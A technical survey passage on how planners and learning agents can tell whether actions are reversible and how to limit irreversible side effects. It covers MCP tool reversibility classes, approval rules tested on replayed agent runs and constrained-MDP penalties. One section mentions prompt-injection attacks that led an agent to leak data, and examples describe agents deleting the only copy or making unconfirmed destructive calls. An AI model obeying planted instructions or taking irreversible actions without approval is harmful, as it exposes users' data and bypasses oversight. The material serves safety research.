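A reverse plan that works in one state can also do damage in another. Suppose the agent can erase backups. If there was no backup before, erasing the new one undoes *back up*. If there already was one, *back up* changed nothing, so the agent only has to do nothing to undo it, and erasing the backup would destroy something that existed before the agent acted. *Back up* is therefore universally reversible, because the agent can undo it in either case, but not uniformly reversible, because no single plan works in both.

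*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, gives an exact test for whether one plan can undo a STRIPS action in every state. The action must have a reverse plan, and every fact that the action or its reverse plan requires, adds or deletes must be among the action's preconditions. If the reverse plan required any other fact, the agent could take the action when that fact was false and then be unable to carry out the reverse plan. If the action or its reverse plan added or deleted any other fact, two starting states that differed only in that fact would end up identical, and one plan could not restore both. *Back up* fails the test because it adds *backed-up*, which is not one of its preconditions.

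Planning languages usually describe actions for whole types of object, such as loading any package onto any truck. Morak and colleagues extend the definitions to these general descriptions, so one proof that *unload* undoes *load* covers every package and truck. They prove that a planner needs to check only one example for reverse plans that work in every state, as long as the objects in that example are all different.

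The cost of a proof depends on how much it has to cover:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can the agent undo the action wherever a given logical condition holds, whatever objects exist? | undecidable |
| Can it do so for one fixed set of objects? | ExpSpace-complete |
| Does a single reverse plan work in every state? | PSpace-complete |
| Does a single reverse plan of limited length work in every state? | NP-complete |

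No algorithm can answer every case of an undecidable question. An ExpSpace-complete problem can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of its description, while a PSpace-complete problem needs only polynomial memory. If the problem is NP-complete, a program can check a proposed reverse plan quickly, but finding one may take much longer.

Deciding whether an action can be undone is at least as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution. Take any planning problem and add two actions: *start*, which leads from a new state to the problem's initial state, and *finish*, which leads from any goal state back to the new state. The agent can undo *start* if and only if the original problem has a plan. A program that could always decide whether an action is reversible could therefore decide whether any planning problem has a solution.

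Engineers have used reversibility checks in cloud management to confirm that they can undo an operation or to warn users that a change is permanent. In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, Med, Chrpa and colleagues study actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Reversibility checks can miss effects that the model leaves out. For example, if a model of an email program includes the sender's mailbox but not what the recipients know, a planner can prove that deleting a sent message undoes sending it.

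### Learning from experience

An agent without an action model can estimate reversibility from what it observes. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return the environment to an initial state afterwards. The reset policy's value function estimates how well it can do this from each state. A drop in this value indicates that the forward policy has done something irreversible. The estimate depends on the reset policy's skill, so a change that is merely difficult to reverse may look permanent.

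Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, used the order in which states occur. Broken vases tend to come after intact ones, so an agent that learns which states come later also learns something about what it cannot reverse. They trained a function *h* that gives each state a number and tends to rise over time. One version of the training maximises

E[ *h*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − *h*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) ] − λ · E[ (*h*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − *h*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>))² ]

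The first term rewards increases in *h*, and the second keeps them from growing without limit. Suppose a share *p* of the observed moves between states *x* and *y* go from *x* to *y*, and the rest go back. The best value of *h*(*y*) − *h*(*x*) is then (2*p* − 1)/(2λ). This is 0 when moves in the two directions are equally common, and it reaches its maximum when no observed moves go back from *y* to *x*. To discourage irreversible changes, a designer can subtract β times any increase in *h* from the agent's reward.

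The result depends on who generates the experience. If *h* were trained on experience of someone repairing pottery, intact vases would come later than broken ones. Rahaman and colleagues therefore used an agent that acts at random, since random actions are unlikely to repair anything. But such an agent may never reach much of a complex environment.

They tested *h* in several small environments:

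- In a 7×7 grid, a vase disappeared when the agent entered its cell. *h* rose by about the same amount for each vase and stayed level while the agent moved around.
- In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, *h* rose sharply when a box went against a wall.
- In Mountain Car, where a car moves in a valley, *h* was highest with the car at rest at the bottom. This worked only when the researchers added friction. Without it, the car swung back and forth indefinitely and *h* was almost flat.

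*h* still registered the broken vases when the observations contained random noise. A clock in the observations did more harm. Because it always moves forward, *h* rose at every step, and a penalty based on *h* would penalize the agent for the passage of time. Two states can also have the same value of *h* when there is no route between them, so the agent may be unable to go back even if *h* has not changed. And because *h* reflects what random actions tend to do, it is high at the bottom of the valley, even though a skilled driver can get the car out.

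In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues also learned from the order of observations, but compared them in pairs. Their method estimates the probability that one observation comes before another, without human labels. If two observations almost always occur in the same order, the change between them is probably irreversible, and the agent can avoid actions that cause it. As with the arrow of time, the agent needs experience that includes such changes. An agent can break simulated vases without doing harm, but one that manages real files can't be allowed to delete people's only copies to learn that deletion is irreversible.

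### Declaring it for each tool

Many language-model agents call software tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other programs. A tool's developer can attach hints, for example that the tool only reads data or may be destructive. The hints do not specify how to reverse a call, who has the authority to reverse it, what that costs or how long it remains possible.

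Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes that cover these points:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent. | act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state. | act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost. | ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
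| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. | ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it. | never act without approval |

A call belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore that state, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log may meet the first requirement without meeting the others. A call's class can also depend on its arguments, and any tool the system does not recognise goes into R4.

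Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Their program assigned the expected class in all 738 test cases. But they derived the expected classes from the same rules the program uses, so the tests show only that it follows those rules.

For 481 of the tools, the draft class could be compared with the developer's hints. Read-only tools were mapped to R0 and other tools to R1, R3 or R4, depending on whether the hints described them as destructive and as reaching outside systems. The class based on the hints differed from the draft class for 118 tools. It was higher for 85 of them and lower for 33. No combination of hints maps to R2, the class for compensable tools, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison were among the mismatches. If an agent needed approval to use any tool classed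 R2 or higher, replacing the draft classes with the hints would change the requirement for 61 tools. Of these, 20 would no longer need approval and 41 would newly need it.

Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and 6 lower. Sufi is a coauthor and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools, so the review was not an independent check and does not show which ratings were right. The sample also included every tool the draft rated R1 or R2, so it does not give an error rate for the whole list. Of the 31 tools the draft put in R1, the restorable class, Sufi kept only one there and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. The draft and the review differed over whether outsiders might see a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for the recovery failing.

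### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also used 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to work out when different rules would have made the agent stop for approval. Some runs were ordinary tasks, and in others an attacker had planted instructions in the data the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they traced it to a particular action in 29 of these.

The main rule, the session guard, treats data as potentially exposed once the agent has read it. From then on, the guard puts any call that could send data outside into R4, unless the user has approved the destination in advance.

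| Rule | Traced attack actions stopped for approval (of 29) | Requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| ask before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard would have caught 11 more attack actions than asking before every write, with only 9 more approval requests. It would have caught all 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a way to leak data, which a simple read/write split misses. The guard did not reduce the number of interruptions, although Waghmare and Sufi had expected it to. A replay can't show whether users would have refused the harmful actions, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

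### Testing whether the undo works

A declaration that a call is restorable can be tested. Waghmare and Sufi ran one test with Git, a program that saves successive versions of a set of files, called commits. The draft put the commit tool in R1 because a soft reset moves the history back by one commit without changing the files. For an ordinary commit, the reset restored everything they measured.

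The soft reset did not fully undo a commit that the agent made in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work. Git keeps markers that record an unfinished merge, and the commit removed them. The soft reset restored the history, the files and the list of changes ready to commit, but not the markers, so Git no longer treated the merge as in progress. Another procedure might restore the markers, but the declared one does not, so the R1 label needs a condition.

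The same action can also have different results in different programs. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box and reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. A tool's name, such as "close tab", is therefore not enough to determine its class.

### Later edits and disclosure

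Even an undo that restores the earlier state exactly can do damage if someone else has been working in the meantime. The definition of a reverse plan assumes that only the agent acts. Suppose an agent edits a shared report, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and the agent later restores the version from before its edit. This deletes the colleague's paragraph along with the agent's edit.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring an edited file. The first puts back a saved copy of the whole file, and the second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third is a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and is meant to remove only the agent's changes. Each method's result was the same for all four test files.

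| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody edits the file | original restored | original restored | original restored |
| a colleague edits another paragraph | colleague's work lost | file left as it is | agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| a colleague edits the same line | colleague's work lost | file left as it is | file left as it is |

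Leaving the file as it is protects the colleague's work but does not undo the agent's mistake, so a person has to fix it. A similar problem arose in Git, where a command to go back one commit removed a colleague's later commit and left the agent's in place. In a database, the agent undid the creation of a table by deleting it, which also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that checked only for that would have passed.

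Deleting a document does not undo its disclosure. If an agent publishes a private document and then deletes it, the website returns to its earlier state, but anyone who read the document still knows what it said. In planning terms, "the document is online" and "an outsider has read it" are separate fluents, and deleting the document changes only the first. A backup doesn't help either, since the owner never lost the document. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberate delivery to outsiders in R4, even when the agent can delete the message, and they do not let anyone lower that class. They are less strict about notifications that a change triggers incidentally, and they acknowledge that the boundary between the two cases needs clearer rules.

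### Acting on the declarations

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, combine declaration with a simple form of derivation. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down how reversible it is, and before each call the program looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it. Each undo step gets a score based on one of five declared relations:

| Declared relation | Score |
|---|---|
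| another tool reverses the change exactly | *w* |
| the change is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| another tool partly makes up for the change | *w* · (1 − loss) |
| the call uses up something for good | 0 |
| the call has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is the author's confidence in the declaration, between 0 and 1. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, a partial remedy with confidence 0.95 and loss 0.1 scores 0.855, so the program allows the call. The program does not carry out the undo sequence or simulate the full result of the call, so a sequence that passes may still fail.

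They tested this on simulated customer service with six language models, running each model 150 times in each of three industries. Task reward ranged from 0 to 1.

| Industry | Models that earned more reward with POLAR | Range of changes in reward |
|---|---|---|
| airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| retail | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

The airline gains came from the weaker models. In retail, the program often blocked returns and exchanges, which may explain the losses there, since these actions are hard to reverse but are what customers ask for.

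It is unclear whether looking for an undo sequence helped. No airline tool exactly reverses another, so when Kang and colleagues restricted the program to exact reversals, it blocked nearly every change. With one of the weaker models, this version still did about as well as the full version, gaining 0.087 in reward compared with 0.080. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the experiment did not measure how much damage the program prevented.

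A designer can instead train the model to be careful. *Small agents should know what their tools do* divides tools into four kinds: those that only compute, those that read, those that make correctable changes, and those that are destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. The model has to get the user's confirmation before any destructive call.

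Qwen3-4B, a small model, learned to confirm destructive calls on a set of office tools, where it had made 94 unconfirmed ones in 498 tasks before training. The habit did not carry over to an online shop with tools it had never seen. In 547 shopping tasks, the original model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls and the trained model made 24. Another version made 19, even though it saw each tool's declared effect in its description and trained with some of the tools renamed so that it could not simply associate confirmation with particular names. A separate program that checks the declarations before each call does not depend on the model having learned the habit.

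Declared classes can also help when users change their minds partway through a task. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify actions as idempotent (in their usage, changing nothing outside the agent), reversible, compensable or irreversible. When an earlier action conflicts with the new request, putting it right takes no work if it was idempotent, as much work as its inverse if it was reversible, and always some work if it was compensable. If it was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new request. These results follow directly from the definitions, so their usefulness depends on putting actions in the right classes. Zhai, Li and Wang class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would put it in R4. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong venue for a dinner, but not if it revealed a secret.

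The method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, and keeps all earlier work. In tests with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event, another language model rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the changed request | Quality | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
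| continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |

The difference in quality between the last two rows was not statistically significant. The test made it easy to save work because the changed request always arrived right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so there was usually only one step to discard. In a separate test with a scripted stand-in for the language model, Zhai and colleagues delayed the request until the agent had taken all its compensable and irreversible actions. Going back to the earliest conflict then discarded 2.10 steps on average, compared with 7.67 for starting again, and the results were similar in quality whichever response the agent used.

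## What constraints and penalties can each express

When an agent knows the result of every action, including that a deletion can't be undone, a designer can often get the same behaviour from a hard constraint or a penalty. The two differ more when the agent has to take risks.

### Risk in the disk example

Suppose that one backup tape in a hundred is faulty. The agent cannot tell that a backup has failed, and a second copy on the same tape would fail too. As before, success is worth 20 and each step costs 1. The designer subtracts a penalty of β if the owner loses the data. The agent's three courses have these expected returns:

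- delete the folder: 19 − β
- back up the folder, then delete it: 14 − 0.01β
- refuse: 0

Backing up first beats deleting outright if 14 − 0.01β > 19 − β, or β > 5/0.99 ≈ 5.05. It beats refusing if β < 1,400.

| β | Delete | Back up, then delete | Refuse | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 13.97 | 0 | delete |
| 10 | 9 | 13.9 | 0 | back up, then delete |
| 100 | −81 | 13 | 0 | back up, then delete |
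| 2,000 | −1,981 | −6 | 0 | refuse |

The lower boundary is close to 5, the number of points the agent loses by taking the extra steps. The upper boundary is 1,400, which is the 14 points the agent gains by finishing the task divided by the 1% risk. If only one tape in 10,000 were faulty, the upper boundary would be 140,000. No fixed β gives the data priority in every case, because the agent will accept a small enough risk.

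If the agent has no backup tool, it can only delete the folder, for 19 − β, or refuse, for 0, so it deletes whenever β is below 19. With β at 10, the agent backs up the folder when it has the tool and destroys the only copy when it doesn't. A hard rule against losing the data would make it refuse when it has no tool. A β between 19 and 1,400 gives the sensible result in both cases, but a designer who had only watched the agent work with the tool would have no reason to prefer 100 to 10.

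The hard rule also handles the faulty tapes poorly. If the action model leaves out the faults, the planner backs up the folder, deletes it and loses the data one time in a hundred. If the model includes the faults and the rule allows no risk, deleting the folder breaks the rule even after a backup, so the agent can only refuse. It would refuse even if only one tape in a million were faulty.

### A limit on average losses

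A constrained MDP allows some risk but limits it. If *J*<sub>*R*</sub>(π) is the expected reward of policy π, *J*<sub>*C*</sub>(π) is its expected cost and α is the limit, the problem is to

maximise *J*<sub>*R*</sub>(π) subject to *J*<sub>*C*</sub>(π) ≤ α

In the disk example, let the cost be the number of folders lost and set α to 0.1. Always backing up first has an expected cost of only 0.01, so the agent can earn more by sometimes skipping the backup. If it skips the backup with probability *q*, the limit requires

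*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*) ≤ 0.1

The largest *q* that satisfies this is 0.09/0.99, or 1/11. The best policy therefore deletes the folder without a backup one time in eleven, which raises the expected reward from 14 to about 14.45. The owner may have meant 0.1 as the most they could tolerate, but the agent uses all of it to gain more reward.

A limit on an average also lets safe cases offset dangerous ones. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first action counts. On the right, the agent gets one point of reward and one point towards the constraint. On the left, it can stay and get nothing, or move right, which gains a point of reward but loses a point towards the constraint. The expected total for the constraint must not fall below zero. An agent that always starts on the left must therefore always stay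 there. If it starts there only three-quarters of the time, the best policy stays with probability 2/3, because the constraint points from starting on the right offset those lost by moving. Similarly, if nine in ten folders already had sound backups, an agent could delete every folder without making any new backups and still lose only 0.1 folders per deletion on average.

Programs often solve constrained MDPs with a Lagrange multiplier, a price λ that they adjust until the constraint holds. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the combined objective as

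*L*(π, λ) = *J*<sub>*R*</sub>(π) − λ · (*J*<sub>*C*</sub>(π) − α)

The agent chooses π to maximize *L*, and the program looks for the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes this maximum. In the disk example, the maximum is 19 − 0.9λ for λ below 5.05 and 14 + 0.09λ for λ from 5.05 to 1,400. It is smallest at λ of about 5.05, where it equals 14.45, the reward of the best policy under the limit.

A fixed penalty of 5.05 does not produce the same policy. At that penalty, deleting outright and backing up first are both worth about 13.95, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one-in-eleven mixture to any other, or to deleting outright every time. With a slightly smaller penalty it always deletes outright, and with a slightly larger one it always backs up first.

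| Limit on expected losses | Best policy | Expected reward | Fixed penalties that single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always delete outright | 19 | below 5.05 |
| 0.1 | delete outright 1 time in 11, otherwise back up first | 14.45 | none |
| 0.01 | always back up first | 14 | between 5.05 and 1,400 |
| 0.005 | back up and delete half the time, otherwise refuse | 7 | none |
| 0 | always refuse | 0 | above 1,400 |

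*ReLOAD* (2023) calls this mistake the scalarization fallacy. Every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some constrained MDPs every optimal policy is randomised. The paper notes an exception when the limits are close to the highest or lowest possible value, where one of the rewards dominates. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) describes the same fallacy and gives an example in which the optimal policy also mixes two actions.

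How the program adjusts λ affects which policy the designer gets. Tessler and colleagues let the policy adapt quickly and raise λ slowly until the constraint holds. In the disk example, the agent would switch to always backing up once λ passed 5.05, and the program could stop there. This policy earns slightly less than the best mixture but loses far less data.

If λ can also fall, the agent keeps switching between two policies. While it always deletes outright, its losses exceed the limit by 0.9, so λ rises. While it always backs up, its losses are 0.09 under the limit, so λ falls a tenth as fast. The agent spends about one-eleventh of the updates deleting outright, which matches the best mixture on average, but at any moment it follows only one of the two policies. If the designer stops training while the agent is deleting outright, the agent will never make backups. Szepesvári found this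 kind of oscillation in a simulation with one state and two actions. The policy settled at its best value only when λ changed faster than the policy, the reverse of the usual arrangement, and λ then failed to settle.

Some designers would reject a randomised policy anyway. Szepesvári points out that it is hard to explain or take responsibility for a system that acts at random, such as a driverless car. In the disk example, excluding randomness lowers the score by only 0.45 points. In general, though, deciding whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, while linear programming can decide this efficiently for randomised policies under a single constraint.

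### Ranking policies with a single reward

The disk example rules out one kind of reward, the task reward minus a fixed penalty for damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a more general result about Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They considered rules that rank policies by their expected return on each of several such rewards. A single Markovian reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does.

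They applied this to an agent that must reach a threshold on one reward and then maximise another. Policies below the threshold rank by the first reward, and policies that reach it rank higher, in order of the second. No single Markovian reward gives this ranking except in three cases:

- No policy gets above the threshold.
- Every policy reaches the threshold.
- The two rewards already rank all policies in the same way.

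The disk example shows why. Some policies delete outright with probability *q* and otherwise back up first. With losses capped at 0.1, these policies get better as *q* rises from 0 to 1/11 and worse after that. Under any single Markovian reward, their expected return is *q* times the return for deleting outright plus (1 − *q*) times the return for backing up first. This is linear in *q*, so it cannot rise and then fall.

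A single reward also can't express strict priorities, where safety comes first and the task only breaks ties, unless the safety and task rewards conflict completely, agree completely, or one of them is the same for every policy. The same is true of the goal of maximizing whichever reward is lowest, unless one reward is always the lowest.

These results depend on a strict definition of expressing a task. By a weaker definition, a reward expresses a task if it makes the desired policy the best one. Skalse and Abate show that rewards can then express any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, by giving 0 for that action and −1 for every other. For "back up first, then delete", any β between 5.05 and 1,400 also works. But no Markovian reward can make a randomised policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, the only best one.

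Skalse and Abate prefer the demanding definition because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the same reason. The demanding definition is less relevant to a planner that finds the best plan in a small problem, since it never uses the ranking of the other plans. The weaker definition is easy to satisfy, but to use the −1 construction, the designer must already know the right action in every state.

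Skalse and Abate also describe a comparison by Miura, which divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A constrained MDP expresses the task if only the acceptable ones meet its limits, and a reward does so if only the acceptable ones are optimal. By this standard too, constrained MDPs can express more. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) similarly showed that a reward that stays the same over time cannot represent a wider class of problems, which includes constrained MDPs.

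This bears on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true, building on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The axioms imply that a gamble between two options is never better than both of them. The capped agent violates this because it prefers a one-in-eleven chance of deleting outright to either fixed course. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives that break the axioms are reasonable. In the disk example, few owners would want the behaviour that a reward cannot single out.

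### Staying able to return

A rule such as "always be able to return to the starting state" is a modal property because it concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever goes back. Skalse and Abate define a modal reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *p*), which depends on the state, the action and the transition probabilities *p*. For example, an agent might get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which it cannot return to the start.

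In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can replace a modal reward. The designer works out which states allow a return and writes the result into the reward. But no single ordinary reward is equivalent to a modal reward in every environment, unless the modal reward is vacuous. This part of the theorem follows almost immediately from the definition, because a modal reward is called vacuous when a single ordinary reward works in every environment. Its importance depends on how often designers need non-vacuous modal rewards.

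Suppose the disk agent must always be able to put the folder back on the disk, and that its *recover* action works in one office but does nothing in another, where the tape drive is broken. After a successful backup and a deletion, only the agent in the first office can still restore the folder. Both agents have passed through the same states and taken the same actions, so an ordinary reward function gives them the same reward. A designer could write a different reward function for each office, but would have to know about the broken drive.

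Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, in which an agent is supposed to cope with environments that nobody has modelled. They also think modal tasks may be safer when a simulation is inaccurate. An agent trained to stay out of states from which it could quickly reach danger has some margin for error, whereas one trained only to avoid the danger may get very close to it.

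The theorem does not make modal tasks impossible to learn. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation already use penalties that depend on what the agent could do next, and the agent calculates or learns these possibilities instead of having them written into its reward. Skalse and Abate sketch a more general method along the same lines, but did not implement it. The agent learns a value function *V*<sub>1</sub> for a side task, such as returning to the start, while it learns the main task. Its reward for moving to state *s*′ could then be

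*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · tanh(*V*<sub>1</sub>(*s*′))

The function tanh is 0 when *V*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and approaches 1 as *V*<sub>1</sub> grows, so the agent gets no reward for a move after which it cannot return. This discourages dead ends only if *R* is never negative. If each step has a reward of −1, as in the disk example, a move into a dead end would get 0 instead, making the dead end attractive. For the other kind of rule, about keeping away from danger, the suggested reward is *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) − *V*<sub>1</sub>(*s*′), where *V*<sub>1</sub> measures how quickly the agent could reach an unsafe state. This formula also works when *R* is negative.

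The agent is not supposed to keep returning to the start, so it has to learn *V*<sub>1</sub> from experience gathered while doing something else. Q-learning allows this. Skalse and Abate point out that an agent focused on its main task may rarely visit the states from which it could learn about the way back, which could slow learning.

### One future or many

Formal rules can have the same limitation as ordinary rewards. PDDL3 operators such as `always` and `sometime` describe the sequence of states a plan passes through. Linear temporal logic (LTL) also describes one sequence at a time, with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Skalse and Abate note that LTL can express only what does happen, not what could happen.

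A small example shows that LTL cannot express "always able to return". Consider two environments, each with a starting state and a second state. In both, the agent can stay where it is or move from the start to the second state. Only in the first environment can it also move back. Every sequence of states possible in the second environment is therefore also possible in the first. An LTL formula holds in an environment if every possible sequence of states satisfies it, so any formula that holds in the first environment also holds in the second. A formula for "always able to return" would have to hold in the first but not in the second, so no such LTL formula exists.

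The closest LTL formula requires the agent to always eventually return. In the disk example, the agent would have to restore the folder, filling the space it had just freed.

Computation tree logic (CTL) treats the future as a tree that branches wherever more than one thing could happen. Its operators combine a choice of branches with a time:

- AG φ: on all branches, φ is true at every point.
- EF φ: on at least one branch, φ is true at some point.

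"Always able to return to the start" is AG EF *start*. Wherever the agent goes, some continuation leads back.

To apply this to a plan, a planner has to check EF *start* in each state the plan visits, considering every action available there. If it considered only the plan's actions, there would be just one branch, and "can return" would mean the same as "does return". A probabilistic version of CTL can also require a minimum chance of returning. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner could estimate whether such formulas are true and receive a reward that depends on the answers.

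A designer who has an accurate action model can avoid CTL by listing the states from which a return is possible and requiring the plan to stay within them. The earlier PDDL3 rule for the disk does something similar:

`(always (or (on-disk) (backed-up)))`

If *recover* works, these are exactly the states in which the agent can have the folder on the disk, now or later. If the tape drive is broken, the rule still ensures that a copy exists, but not that the agent can restore it. This is the planning counterpart of the theorem about modal rewards, because the designer has written what is possible in one environment into a rule about states.

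The goal-preserving compilation of Klassen and colleagues partly achieves this without such a list. The planner checks EF for another agent's goal by searching for a route to it from the plan's final state. But it checks only that state, whereas AG EF applies to every state. Klassen and colleagues also call their treatment "somewhat myopic" because it does not consider sequences of goals that may arise later.

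### Harm that depends on history

Some damage depends on what the agent has done over a whole run. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a driverless car that goes fast through puddles. Its user may tolerate an occasional splash but not frequent ones. The car's model includes only what it needs for navigation and does not record past splashes, so the current state and action do not determine the harm.

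In one version of the example, a mild side effect occurs if the car spends more than 25% of its journey driving fast through puddles with no pedestrians nearby. A fixed penalty for each splash would also discourage splashes the user would accept. The number of splashes alone doesn't determine whether the side effect occurs, because three splashes exceed the limit in a journey of ten steps but not in one of twenty. Srivastava and colleagues point out more generally that the penalty for a run may not divide into separate amounts for each step.

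A designer could add the missing history to the state, but this may make the original planning problem too large to solve. Srivastava and colleagues instead learn a finite-state controller, a small machine that moves between nodes as it reads the agent's run and predicts the kind of side effect at the end. Their method has three steps:

1. The agent collects runs, and a person or another source of feedback labels the severity of the side effects in each.
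2. A learning algorithm estimates how the controller should move between its nodes and which label it should give at the end.
3. The agent plans again in a constrained MDP whose states combine the original state with the controller's current node.

The new problem limits the expected frequency of each kind of side effect and how much value the agent may lose on its main task, called the slack. The user sets both limits, so this is a constraint with learned content. In tests on two domains, the method did better than an earlier approach that linked side effects to single actions.

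The designer still supplies the features the controller reads, such as whether pedestrians are near a puddle. A controller with a fixed number of nodes also cannot track an exact percentage over journeys of unlimited length, so it can only approximate a 25% rule.

Planning constraints have a similar problem. The avoid conditions that Steinmetz and colleagues studied test one state at a time, so they can limit the number of splashes only if the state includes a count. Other PDDL3 constraints refer to earlier states, and compilers add fluents to record the history these constraints need. Reward machines record history for rewards. Subramani and colleagues describe a reward machine as an automaton that follows the agent's run and changes the reward function as it moves between its own states. A designer could use one to penalise every splash after the second.

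### Degrees of harm

LTL gives each run a value of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and ranks policies by their probability of satisfying it. Subramani and colleagues point out that LTL therefore cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. If one policy breaks no vases, another breaks one and a third breaks a hundred, at least two of them get the same score. A penalty of β per broken vase gives all three different scores, but the unreachability penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested would not.

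Planners can also represent degrees of harm if the designer gives each vase its own PDDL3 preference. A penalty can apply to a combination of facts, such as losing both the folder and its backup. Keyder and Geffner convert a utility of −8 for that combination into a utility of 8 for avoiding it, which the planner can treat like any other soft goal.

LTL can also express distinctions that Markovian rewards cannot. Suppose an agent runs forever and has a 0.01% chance of breaking a vase at each step. The vase is certain to break eventually, so the probability that it always stays intact is 0, compared with 1 if the agent never risks it. Under an LTL constraint, any constant risk per step, however small, therefore counts as complete failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected penalty for the breakage is only about 1% of β, because the vase will probably break far in the future. Subramani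 and colleagues prove that the value of a policy under a discounted Markovian reward always changes gradually as the policy changes, so it cannot jump as the LTL probability does.

They also show that some objectives cannot be expressed by any score for individual runs, even one that depends on the whole history. For example, an agent might need to succeed with a probability of at least 50%, with no credit for doing better. If a successful run scores more than an unsuccessful one, the agent always gains by making success more likely, even above 50%. A limit on the probability of damage has the same form.

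Ordinary penalties also have trouble expressing a special fear of large losses. At β per folder, a 1% chance of losing a hundred folders has the same expected penalty as losing one folder for certain, though an owner might find the first much worse. Economists model this fear by applying a curved function to the total outcome. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can reproduce the effect of this function over all conceivable runs. A Markovian reward that keeps the runs in the same order can change the total return only by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

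A suitable reward may still exist for a particular environment. For example, if the state records how many folders are already missing, the designer can increase the penalty with each further loss. Skalse and Abate acknowledge such exceptions, but note that constructing the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the same reward may produce different behaviour in another environment.

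## The work of specifying what must not change

People have to supply the content of any rule or penalty. The table separates what they must describe about the world from what they must describe about harm.

| Method | Description of the world | Description of harm | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dont-disturb` or PDDL3 constraint | fluents, starting state, action model | every condition to protect | none |
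| goal-preserving planner | fluents, starting state, every agent's actions | goals that others may pursue | a weight for each goal |
| relative reachability | states, and what follows if the agent does nothing | a baseline | β and a discount factor |
| attainable utility preservation in SafeLife | observations only | none, apart from doing nothing as the standard of comparison | β and the number of auxiliary functions |
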